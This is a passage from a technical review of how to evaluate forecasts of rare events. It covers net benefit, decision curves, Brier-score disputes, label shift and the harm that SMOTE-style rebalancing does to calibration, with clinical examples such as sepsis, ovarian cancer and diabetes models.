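E-values usually have less power than an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. The case study compared methods of forecasting rain at four European airports, and the two kinds of test mostly agreed. But when they tested whether one method was better at forecasting five days ahead in Brussels, the ordinary test gave a *p*-value of 0.0002, while the e-value was 17, just short of the threshold of 20. An evaluator who can fix the sample size in advance and wait should therefore use the ordinary test. For a continuing warning service, where people will look at the results as they come in, the e-value is safer. *Sequentially valid tests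 for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to test calibration.

### When almost no events will occur

If no events occur in the test, the lowest forecast gets the best Brier and log scores, so ZERO beats every other forecast. Lerch and colleagues saw a related effect in a simulation with 100 observations per test. As they moved the weight to more extreme values, the weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast that gave extremes too low a probability.

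When no events have occurred, an interval for the event rate is more informative than the scores. After 10,000 independent cases without an event, the 95% interval for the average rate runs from zero to 0.037%. This is strong evidence against a forecast of 0.1% for every case, because at that rate the chance of seeing no events would be only 1 in 22,000. It can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.0001%, because even at 0.01% there would be a 37% chance of seeing no events.

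An evaluator with too few events may be able to find more elsewhere. Riley and colleagues suggest combining records from several hospitals or studies, and earthquake researchers can test a model over a larger region. Pooling works best if the evaluator also checks each hospital, study or region separately where there are enough events, because pooled results can hide forecasts that are too high in one hospital and too low in another.

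The evaluator can also test the same model on a milder, more common version of the event. Earthquakes above magnitude 5 are roughly ten times as common as those above magnitude 6, so they provide a much better test of a model that forecasts both. Poor performance on this test would be a good reason to distrust the model's forecasts of large earthquakes, but good performance is weaker evidence in their favor, because the model may still be wrong about how often small earthquakes lead to large ones.

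An evaluator needs few events to compare forecasts that are very far apart. Suppose one forecaster gives every case 1% and another gives 0.01%. A single event is 100 times as probable under the first forecast, while a run of about 300 cases without an event is about 20 times as probable under the second. The evaluator has to count both the events and the cases without one, and she has to choose the forecasters and the cases before the outcomes are known. If she waits until after a disaster to look for someone who gave it a high probability, she faces the forecaster's dilemma again.

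## Weighing misses against false alarms

A hospital deciding whether to adopt MODEL needs to know if it would lead to better decisions than treating everyone or treating nobody. The answer depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, so a good Brier score doesn't settle it, no matter how many events the test included. The same comparison determines the threshold, which was given in the earlier examples.

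### Choosing a threshold from the harms

Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the event, compared with leaving her untreated, and let *H* be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. If a patient's probability of the event is *q*, treating her brings an average benefit of *qB* and an average harm of (1 − *q*)*H*. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is at least as large as the harm, which means:

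*q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ *H*/*B*

The threshold *t* is the probability at which the two sides are equal. Its odds, *t*/(1 − *t*), are therefore *H*/*B*, and:

Threshold = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that rates quality of life out of 100. Treatment lowers a healthy person's quality of life from 100 to 96, so *H* is 4, and raises that of a person with the disease from 34 to 94, so *B* is 60. The threshold is therefore 4/64, or 6.25%. At that threshold, the benefit of one necessary treatment equals the harm of 15 unnecessary ones.

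*B* measures how much the treatment helps, not how bad the disease is. If treatment raised patients from 34 to only 54, *B* would be 20 and the threshold would be 16.7%, even though the untreated disease would be just as bad.

Doctors can rarely put numbers on *H* and *B*, but they may be able to say how many unnecessary treatments they would accept for each necessary one. An answer of 49 means a threshold of 2%, and an answer of nine means 10%. Van Calster and colleagues insist that choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. They criticise picking the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which in effect sets the threshold at the base rate.

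### Net benefit and the decision curve

Once the threshold is known, hits and false alarms can go on the same scale:

Net benefit = hits/*n* − (false alarms/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients. Multiplying false alarms by the odds of the threshold puts them in the same units as hits, so net benefit is measured in hits per patient. Misses also lower net benefit, because each one means one fewer hit.

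In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which uses this formula, but the idea is much older. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to C. S. Peirce, who joined the argument over Finley's tornado forecasts. Peirce gave each hit a profit and each false alarm a loss. Dividing his total by the profit per hit gives net benefit.

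At a 2% threshold, MODEL selects 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, with 82 hits and 918 false alarms. Its net benefit is 0.0082 − 0.0918/49 = 0.0063. Treating everyone gives 0.01 − 0.99/49 = −0.0102, and treating nobody always gives 0.

| Threshold | MODEL | HALVED | REBALANCED | Treat all | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0077 | 0.0077 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | −0.0102 | −0.0102 | 0 |
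| 3% | 0.0054 | 0.0045 | −0.0206 | −0.0206 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | −0.1000 | −0.1000 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.0013 | 0 | −0.0148 | −0.2375 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, REBALANCED still selects everyone, which produces 100 hits and 9,900 false alarms. Nine false alarms cancel out one hit at this threshold, so it would take 1,100 hits to offset them. The hospital would do better to ignore REBALANCED and treat nobody. At 3%, the clinic's threshold in the earlier example, net benefit correctly ranks MODEL above HALVED, unlike accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation.

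A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for "treat all" and "treat none". Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a model has to beat both of these defaults. The "treat none" line is flat at zero. The "treat all" line starts at the base rate and falls, crossing zero where the threshold equals the base rate, here 1%. Treating everyone is therefore the better default at thresholds below 1%, and treating nobody is better above that. BASE RATE leads to the better default at every threshold, so a model that beats both lines also beats BASE RATE.

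A doctor reads the plot by finding her own threshold on the horizontal axis and looking for the highest curve there. MODEL's curve is above the curves for both defaults at thresholds between 0.2% and 25%. It selects everyone at lower thresholds and nobody at higher ones, so using it there doesn't change the decision.

The size of a gap can also be converted into a number of patients. At a 2% threshold, MODEL's lead of 0.0063 over "treat none" is worth as much as 63 extra hits per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. When the default is to treat everyone, it is more natural to count the unnecessary treatments avoided, by dividing the gap by the odds of the threshold. At 0.5%, MODEL's lead of 0.0027 over "treat all" is worth as much as avoiding 5,400 unnecessary treatments per 10,000 patients without missing anyone.

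The choice of unit can affect how impressive a model looks. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) compares a simple test that has 90% sensitivity and specificity with a complex one that has 99%, for a disease that half the patients have. At a 10% threshold, the complex test leads by 0.05 per patient when measured in hits and by 0.45 when measured in unnecessary treatments avoided. The unit doesn't change which test is better, but a reader could easily think the lead is small in the first unit and large in the second.

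### What net benefit requires of the probabilities

Selecting a patient whose true probability is *q* changes the expected total by *q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *q* is above *t*, so no forecast can beat the true probabilities on average. But net benefit is not strictly proper, because at any one threshold a wrong forecast does equally well if it puts every patient on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. This is why HALVED ties with MODEL at 2% and 10%.

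Only a miscalibrated model can do worse than the defaults on average. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a curve for the best net benefit the model could achieve at each threshold if its probabilities were recalibrated. For both HALVED and REBALANCED, that curve is MODEL's. At a 10% threshold, REBALANCED's net benefit is 0.103 below its best curve, and the hospital could close the whole gap by dividing REBALANCED's odds by 99.

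A related measure, expected cost, is calculated at whichever cut-off makes it lowest in the data, rather than at the cut-off implied by the relative harms of misses and false alarms. For the ADNEX model of ovarian tumours, Van Calster and colleagues find that the best cut-off is 6% when a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. It would be 10% if the model's probabilities were calibrated, but they were too low. Expected cost therefore shows how well a model could perform with the best cut-off, while net benefit shows how well it performs when doctors take its probabilities at face value.

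### The case against the Brier score

Assel, Vickers and colleagues argue that choosing a test by its Brier score can lead to the wrong choice for patients. In one example, a surgeon wants to know whether cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly benign, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence. One test has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the other has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

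A Brier score requires a probability for each test result. If that probability is the share of patients with spread after each result, the specific test scores 0.117 and the sensitive one 0.139, so the test that misses half the cases gets the better score. The gap is much wider (0.14 against 0.41) if a positive result counts as 100% and a negative one as 0%. At a 5% threshold, net benefit reverses the order, with 0.098 for the specific test and 0.169 for the sensitive one. Treating everyone without testing gives 0.158, which is better than following the specific test.

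The figure of 0.098 assumes that the surgeon leaves the nodes in place whenever the specific test is negative. But 11.6% of patients with a negative result have spread, so a surgeon who knew this and had a 5% threshold would operate anyway. She would then get 0.158, the same as treating everyone, so the specific test would make no difference instead of doing harm. The sensitive test would still be better, at 0.169.

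The choice between the tests depends on the threshold. At 20%, which is the base rate, they tie with a net benefit of 0.09 each. When the threshold equals the base rate, net benefit is the base rate times the Peirce score, which is 0.45 for both tests. Above 20%, the specific test is better. The Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, most of which are above 20%.

Assel and colleagues also compare two models with errors in opposite directions. The model that underestimates risk has the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the one that overestimates it has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). Overestimating risk is the safer error when misses are much worse than false alarms. Assel and colleagues have used the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt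 a test.

### Averaging over the plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues reply that an evaluator can average over only the plausible thresholds. Suppose these run from *a* to *b*, and a false alarm costs *t* and a miss 1 − *t*, as in the derivation of the Brier score. Then:

Average cost = [average of (*y* − *p*′)² − average of (*y* − *y*′)²] / (2(*b* − *a*))

Here *p*′ is the forecast, raised to *a* if it is below *a* and lowered to *b* if it is above *b*, and *y*′ is the outcome adjusted the same way. The evaluator only has to calculate two Brier scores. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences between forecasts that are both below *a* or both above *b*. They also give a version based on the log score.

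For thresholds from 5% to 20%, this score gives the sensitive test 0.12 and the specific one 0.18 (on a scale of twice the average cost, to match the Brier score). Lower is better, so the order now agrees with net benefit at 5%. Flores and colleagues say they reproduced the original results and found almost the same ranking as net benefit for all eight tests, models and defaults. Their figures match the original for the two tests, the defaults and one of the four risk models, but not for the other three. For example, their "well calibrated" model has a Brier score of 0.17, against 0.139 in the original, and does worse than the one that underestimates risk. So those three models are poor evidence for the reply, though the formula doesn't depend on them.

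They also applied the score to four models of breast cancer risk. Recommended risk thresholds for offering the preventive drug tamoxifen range from 1.66% to 3%. A model they had adjusted to work well near 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three, but it did best on the score they applied within that range.

### What each side still has to assume

At a single threshold, the two sides have nothing left to dispute. Both Flores and colleagues and Millard and colleagues prove that:

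Net benefit = base rate − average cost / (1 − *t*)

For any threshold and set of patients, the model with the lowest cost therefore has the highest net benefit. If one model is best at every plausible threshold, it ranks first under both methods. The rankings can differ only when the curves cross, because the evaluator must then weigh a gain at one threshold against a loss at another.

Averaging net benefit assumes that the benefit of a hit is the same at every threshold and only the harm of a false alarm changes. Averaging the Brier costs assumes that the benefit of a hit and the harm of a false alarm add up to a constant. Flores and colleagues defend the second assumption with the example of patients who agree on how bad a disease is but differ in how much they mind the treatment. If the harm of the untreated disease is 1 and the harm of the treatment is *t* for everyone who gets it, a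 false alarm causes harm *t* and a hit reduces harm by only 1 − *t*.

Millard and colleagues show that neither assumption holds in general. For example, the osteoporosis drug teriparatide is more effective than bisphosphonates but also more expensive. A hit is worth the same with either drug only if the extra effectiveness exactly offsets the extra cost. In another example, doctors can give heart patients lifestyle advice alone or add a statin. The Brier assumption holds for these two options only if the statin adds no benefit.

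This disagreement hardly matters for rare events. The two averages differ by a factor of 1/(1 − *t*) at each threshold *t*, and that factor rises only from 1.005 at a threshold of 0.5% to 1.05 at 5%. How the evaluator spreads the weight within that range can matter much more.

The second model from the discussion of ranking merges MODEL's top two groups, but its next 2,000 patients include the other 18 events. If its probabilities are calibrated, it does better than MODEL at thresholds from 0.5% to 0.9%, equally well from 0.9% to 4%, and worse from 4% to 5%. When each percentage point has equal weight, as in the Brier version, MODEL's advantage is two and a half times the second model's. The log version gives more weight to low thresholds, which makes the second model's advantage almost three times MODEL's.

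So the reply answers the objection that the Brier score includes absurd thresholds, but the evaluator still has to justify the range and the weights. Without a good reason for a particular weighting, it is better to show the curves and where they cross. A single number is necessary when a computer has to choose between many models. For example, in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) train a points-based risk score to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits over a set of thresholds. That sum still relies on every hit being worth the same.

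### When the base rate is uncertain

A model may also be used in a new hospital where the event is more or less common. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a score that allows for an uncertain base rate as well as for misses and false alarms that are not equally harmful. The score assumes label shift, meaning that only the proportion of patients with the event changes between hospitals, while patients with the event look the same in both, as do patients without it.

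Under label shift, a new base rate multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, just as discarding non-events did for REBALANCED. If a hospital with a base rate of 2% uses MODEL, the factor is (2/98)/(1/99), or 2.02. A forecast of 4% becomes 7.8%, and a forecast of 25% becomes 40%.

The evaluator chooses a threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms, and sets the lowest and highest plausible base rates. The score is the average net benefit over that range, with the forecasts adjusted to each base rate. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of the base rate, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half its weight on each side of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator doesn't need to repeat the calculation for every base rate, because raising the base rate has the same effect on decisions as lowering the threshold for the original forecasts. The average therefore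 reduces to a log score with clipped forecasts and reweighted cases.

This can reveal errors that don't affect net benefit at the original base rate. At a 10% threshold, MODEL and HALVED tie because they select the same 200 patients. But suppose the base rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. Above 2.6%, the middle group's risk exceeds 10%, and MODEL's adjusted forecasts select those patients. HALVED's don't, even at 5%. Below 0.8%, HALVED also leaves out the top group, whose risk is still above 10%. MODEL therefore has the higher average net benefit across the range.

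Label shift is plausible for diagnosis, where a disease produces similar symptoms wherever it occurs. It is less plausible for predicting future events from causes such as age. If the new hospital has more events only because it has more patients like those in MODEL's top group, those patients' risk is still 25%, and raising their forecast to 40% would be a mistake. The evaluator needs to know why the base rate changed before adjusting for it.

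Flores and colleagues illustrate the approach with forecasts of death in intensive care. The forecasts had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but lower accuracy when the researchers compared the two groups at equal base rates. The forecasts were good at separating African American patients who died from those who survived, but were badly calibrated for this group. The researchers warn that the public dataset had too few African American patients to generalise from. The example measures accuracy, so it doesn't test how the score handles cases where a miss and a false alarm aren't equally harmful.

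The proposal assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The evaluator can let this ratio vary along with the base rate, but the formulas then become hard to compute and interpret. The researchers also list the extra sampling error from reweighting the cases as an unsolved problem.

### Different patients and limited places

A decision curve covers a range of thresholds because doctors and patients can disagree about which one to use. A subtler problem is that people with the same threshold may gain different amounts from treatment. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two groups of patients are the same size, and half of each group has the disease. *H* is 4 and *B* is 60 in the first group, and *H* is 3 and *B* is 45 in the second, so both groups have a threshold of 6.25%. A model with 98% specificity in both groups finds 90% of the cases in the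 first group and 98% in the second.

Across both groups, the model has a net benefit of 0.4693, against 0.4667 for treating everyone. But average quality of life is 91.49 with the model and 91.50 when everyone is treated. In the first group the model does worse than treating everyone, and in the second it does better. Net benefit gives a hit the same weight in both groups, although a hit is worth 60 points in the first and 45 in the second.

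Such a reversal can happen only if the model does better than the alternative in some groups and worse in others, so the first check is to calculate net benefit separately for each group. Wang and colleagues do this for SCORE2, a European model of heart disease risk, at an illustrative threshold of 3%. Overall and among women, using the model is better than treating everyone, but among men it is slightly worse. The overall conclusion would be wrong if treatment were more than 2.16 times as effective for men as for women. A meta-analysis estimated the ratio at 1.87, so the conclusion holds narrowly. Recalibrating the model for men should remove the conflict.

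If the hospital has room for only 200 of the 1,000 patients MODEL selects at a 2% threshold, the net benefit falls from 0.0063 to 0.0047. Flores and colleagues show in their *Critique* that when the number of places is fixed and always filled, the total harm equals a constant minus the number of hits. The ratio of harms then has no effect on which model is best.

Net benefit at one threshold also uses only a small part of the data. At 3%, MODEL and HALVED disagree only about the 800 patients in the middle group. MODEL's lead is 0.0008, with a 95% interval from about −0.0003 to 0.0019, so 10,000 patients are too few to confirm it. With the same patients, MODEL's lead was significant on both the Brier and log scores. A hospital may therefore have good evidence that one model's probabilities are better long before it can show that they improve decisions at its own threshold.

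## Clinical risk models whose verdict depends on the measure

Studies of clinical models often report many measures for the same patients, so readers can check how much the conclusion depends on which measure the researchers emphasise. The clearest examples concern rebalancing, which turns MODEL into REBALANCED.

### Rebalancing the training data

SMOTE, a popular way to rebalance training data, adds artificial events. It takes a real event, picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other events, and places a new case at a random point between the two. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper introducing the method. SMOTE was developed partly out of dissatisfaction with accuracy as a measure. The mammography data in the 2002 paper had the same problem as Finley's tornado forecasts: a decision tree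 was right about 97% of the time, while calling every case a non-event was right 97.68% of the time.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied how rebalancing data affects a model's probabilities. They used the records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant, and predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths on it. They fitted two kinds of logistic regression to data from 2,695 of the women, using the original data and three versions with equal numbers of malignant and benign tumours. One version discarded benign tumours, one duplicated malignant ones and one used SMOTE. They then tested all the models on the other 674 women, whose data they did not rebalance.

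| | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 to 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| Sensitivity at a 50% threshold | 29% to 31% | 69% to 75% |
| Specificity at a 50% threshold | 96% | 74% to 78% |
| Calibration intercept | 0.05 to 0.06 | −1.50 to −1.32 |

Someone who wants to find cancers would choose the rebalanced models in the second row for their higher sensitivity. The original models are more accurate, at about 82% against 75%, and there is no difference in AUROC. But lowering the threshold on the original models to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, produced much the same sensitivity and specificity as rebalancing.

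The intercepts show that rebalancing made the forecasts too high. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so rebalancing should multiply every woman's predicted odds of malignancy by about 4.2. That implies an intercept of −1.44, which is within the range in the table. A woman with a real risk of just over 9% would get a forecast of 30%, so a clinic with a 30% threshold would refer her for cancer surgery by mistake. At thresholds of 30% and above, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better.

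A base rate of 20% is not very low, so the researchers also simulated events with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. They varied the number of patients and predictors, drew 2,000 training sets for each combination, and tested every model on 100,000 new cases. The median AUROC with the original data was never lower than with rebalanced data. Discarding non-events often lowered the AUROC. With 2,500 patients and a 1% base rate, discarding leaves about 25 events and 25 non-events, which is very little data for a model with up to 24 predictors.

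At the 1% base rate, the original models had a median sensitivity of zero at the 50% threshold, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would think rebalancing had made a useless model useful. The rebalanced models had median intercepts of −4.5 or lower, similar to REBALANCED's −4.60. Recalibration corrected the intercepts in nearly every scenario, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is only worth the effort if it improves discrimination.

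They also explain why an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. That study concluded that discarding non-events improved the probabilities because the Brier score had improved among patients who had the event. Testing only on events is the same error that made REBALANCED look better than MODEL.

### Other algorithms, and studies that disagree

To see whether more flexible methods than logistic regression respond differently to rebalancing, Andersen and colleagues retrained models on their ten clinical datasets, which cover 605,842 patients, using methods that included neural networks and several kinds of decision-tree model. Rebalancing lowered the median AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, a large deterioration when the event is rare.

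One dataset was an exception. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million readings:

| Training data | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | **0.22** | **0.016** | 0.11 |
| Non-events discarded | **0.91** | 0.19 | 0.118 | **0.56** |
| Events duplicated | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
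| SMOTE | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.020 | 0.27 |

Discarding non-events gave the best AUROC and the best slope, but the worst Brier score by far. Forecasting the base rate of 1.85% every time would have scored 0.018. The rebalanced forest's forecasts were too high overall, so dividing their odds by a constant would probably repair most of the damage to its Brier score. The original forest's slope of 0.11 means its forecasts were far too extreme. A fair comparison would recalibrate both forests first, which the study did not do. This dataset may therefore favour rebalancing, at least for users who care about the whole ranking and not mainly the top of it.

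A model of cardiovascular death among people with prediabetes is another apparent exception, but a much weaker one. SMOTE gave the best Brier score, 0.176 against 0.201 for the original data. But only about 3% of these people died of cardiovascular disease, so forecasting the base rate for everyone would have scored far better, at about 0.03. SMOTE also lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.62. The "original" model's predicted odds were about 27 times too high, which suggests that it already included some form of rebalancing.

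Recalibration is less straightforward for random forests than for REBALANCED. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) describes two forests trained on data with most non-events discarded. They differed only in how many predictors the trees could consider at each split, and their average forecasts were almost identical. After the standard correction, which here divides the odds by about 33, one forest's average forecast was 4.9% higher than the other's. The correction lowered one forest's highest forecast from 98.4% to 64.9% and the other's from 95.2% to 37.3%. Close to 100%, a small difference in probability is a large difference in odds, so the corrected forecasts depend on modelling choices that hardly mattered before. Recalibrating against outcomes in data with the real base rate is therefore safer than relying on the formula alone, but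 it may not be enough. According to Andersen and colleagues, standard recalibration did not fully repair models trained on rebalanced data in simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025).

Some studies report that rebalancing improves calibration. *Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Emergency Department Based on Machine Learning*, in which 0.5% of the patients had a cardiac arrest, reports that calibration improved overall as the researchers raised the share of events in the data. This is expected if they rebalanced the validation patients too, because REBALANCED is also well calibrated on a test set where half the cases are events. If they did not, the errors were still large. With events raised to 10% of the data, the average calibration error ranged from 1 to 4 percentage points, two to eight times the real base rate.

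*Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues that is more favourable to resampling. Yang and colleagues combined several resampling methods and reported better detection of rare deaths after surgery and better results at other hospitals. Higher forecasts alone could improve detection at a fixed threshold, but they could not explain the better results at other hospitals, so this finding deserves a test with recalibrated probabilities.

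In their own model of death after heart surgery, Miguel-Medina and colleagues avoided resampling so as not to distort the data. They instead gave each death more weight in training, so that deaths and survivors counted equally overall, but this affects the probabilities in the same way as resampling. With 8% of patients dying, each death counted as much as 11.5 survivors, which tends to turn a real risk of 8% into a forecast of 50%. The AUROC of 0.968 is also hard to interpret, because one of the model's predictors is whether the patient had a complication after the operation, which a surgeon deciding whether to operate doesn't yet know.

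Published results on SMOTE depend heavily on who does the testing. Intharah and colleagues collected 1,511 published comparisons between SMOTE and proposed improvements. In papers by the improvements' inventors, the new method beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found smaller gains when researchers used strong learning methods and adjusted the threshold, and they found that resampling damages calibration.

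The same review examined 300 randomly chosen applications of SMOTE and estimated that 37% rebalance the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Artificial patients in the training set can then be near-copies of real patients in the test set, which inflates every measure of discrimination. The test set also has the wrong base rate, which hides the miscalibration.

### ADNEX before and after recalibration

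Recalibrating ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, improved its probabilities but worsened its accuracy and several similar measures. The full results from Van Calster and colleagues show how large the changes were. Of the 894 women, 49% had a malignant tumour, so the event was not rare, but the example is unusually well documented. The last six measures below use a 10% threshold.

| | Before | After |
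|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Average calibration error (ICI) | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Cohen's kappa (Heidke score) | 0.592 | 0.392 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The odds ratio was the only summary measure of yes/no forecasts that improved after the recalibration, rising from 37 to 43. A reader who judged the model by accuracy or kappa would conclude that the recalibration had badly damaged it.

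The counts behind the table show why the measures disagree. Before the correction, ADNEX selected 578 women for advanced surgery, with 414 hits and 164 false alarms. After it, the sensitivity and specificity imply 427 hits and 269 false alarms. The correction therefore found 13 more cancers but also led to 105 more unnecessary operations, which is a net increase of 92 mistakes when measured by accuracy. But at a 10% threshold, finding 13 more cancers justifies up to 117 more unnecessary operations, so the correction is slightly worthwhile by that standard.

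Recalibration is only slightly worthwhile at this threshold, though, because the gain in net benefit is equivalent to finding about 1.3 more cancers among the 894 women. The improvement in the Brier score also comes from other thresholds, and it matters mainly to doctors who use those thresholds or quote the probabilities to patients. The researchers fitted the correction to the same women they tested it on, so the calibration and Brier score figures in the right-hand column are somewhat too favorable.

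### Sepsis, suicide and heart failure

The best-known dispute over a rarer outcome concerns a sepsis model that the software company Epic supplied to many US hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic, and calibration was poor. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. A hospital could still have made the model look good by reporting that 95% of patients without an alert had no sepsis, although the same was true of 93% of all patients.

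Those results are several years old and apply to one version of one model. More recently, *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, published up to August 2026, on predicting sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery. Several models had promising discrimination, but complex methods did not reliably beat ordinary regression. Only 15 studies tested their main model on patients from a later period or another hospital, or had independent investigators test it. Nine analysed calibration and seven reported net benefit, so for most of these models we don't know whether a different measure would change the verdict. No study tested prospectively whether patients did better when doctors used the model.

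Suicide is much rarer than sepsis, so the gap between measures is wider. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models. Most had good overall classification accuracy, at 0.80 or more, but for deaths by suicide most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less. The reviewers concluded that the models' ability to predict a future event was close to zero.

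A low positive predictive value is unavoidable at such base rates. Suppose 20 people in 100,000 die by suicide in a year, and a model identifies half of them while wrongly selecting 5% of everyone else. Its positive predictive value is 0.2%, so the people it selects have ten times the average risk. A 0.2% risk is far too low to justify admitting someone to hospital against their will, but it could justify a phone call, so the model's value depends on the intervention.

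In a new heart-failure study, the best model depended on the measure used. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed 572 patients in Vietnam, 53 of whom died in hospital. They trained six models, using SMOTE and extra weight on deaths, and compared them with GWTG-HF, an established points score. The test set had 143 patients, 13 of whom died.

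| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.846 | Random forest |
| AUPRC | 0.33 | GWTG-HF score |
| F1 | 0.358 | GWTG-HF score |
| Accuracy | 74.1% | XGBoost and LightGBM |
| Brier score | 0.085 | CatBoost |

The last two results are worse than they look, because forecasting survival for everyone would be 90.9% accurate, and forecasting the 9.1% death rate for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.083. None of the six new models had a better Brier score than the constant 9.1% forecast, including the random forest with an AUROC of 0.846. The researchers attribute the overestimated risks to "aggressive imbalance correction" and advise recalibrating the models before using their probabilities.

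At the thresholds the researchers chose, the forest found 11 of the 13 deaths with 38 false alarms, and the older score found 12 with 42. The score is better only if a doctor would accept four more false alarms to find one more death. Thirteen deaths are too few to establish which is better on any of these measures, and the researchers say that their comparison of AUROCs is inconclusive.

### A diabetes model that forecast 21% instead of 6%

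*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a Taiwanese hospital that estimates each patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. The system uses a 14-billion-parameter language model further trained on patient records. Among 4,982 patients held back for testing, the average forecast was 21.3%, but only 6.0% developed diabetes. Platt scaling, which in this case amounts to dividing the odds by 4.8, lowered the average forecast to 6.0%.

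The AUROC was 0.737 both before and after the correction, so it doesn't reveal an error that more than tripled the average predicted risk. The error matters for decisions because the system labels patients as high risk if their corrected forecast is at least 5.6%. The same threshold on the uncorrected forecasts would have included people with a real risk of only about 1.2%, half the average risk in the system's lowest group.

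The paper also reports an accuracy of 82%, a sensitivity of 47% and a positive predictive value of 16% at a 50% threshold. These figures must come from the uncorrected forecasts, because calibrated forecasts would have had a positive predictive value above 50%. Forecasting no diabetes for every patient would have been 94% accurate.

After the correction, the probabilities were good in all three risk groups. The high-risk group had an average forecast of 11.5% and an incidence of 11.7%, and the figures were 4.8% and 5.2% for the medium group and 2.4% and 2.2% for the low one. What remains is a modest ability to tell patients apart, as a comparison with two much simpler models on half of the test patients shows:

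| | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | **0.737** | 0.146 | 0.054 |
| XGBoost | 0.731 | **0.211** | **0.053** |
| Logistic regression | 0.697 | 0.130 | 0.057 |

Shueh and colleagues particularly emphasize AUPRC because diabetes is uncommon among these patients. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, clearly beats the language model on AUPRC and matches it on AUROC. Forecasting the base rate of 6% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.056, which the language model improves on by about 4% and XGBoost by about 6%. None of the three measures gives a hospital a strong reason to prefer the language model, which is far larger, for the forecasts themselves.

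The researchers chose the 5.6% threshold because it maximised the Youden index, and it is close to the base rate, as the theory predicts. Using this threshold implies that finding one future case is worth about 17 false alarms. That may be reasonable if a high-risk label leads to a blood test and advice on diet, but the choice should be justified by what happens to the patients.

### What the guidance recommends

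Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (final version, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025). They recommend that every study report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the forecasts for patients with and without the event. Only 17 of the 32 measures were both proper and clearly about either statistical performance or the consequences of decisions.

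The core set would have exposed most of the problems described above. AUROC shows that rebalancing does not improve the ranking, the calibration plot shows the inflated risk estimates, and the decision curve shows whether they lead to worse decisions. For rare events, the calibration plot should have logarithmic axes.

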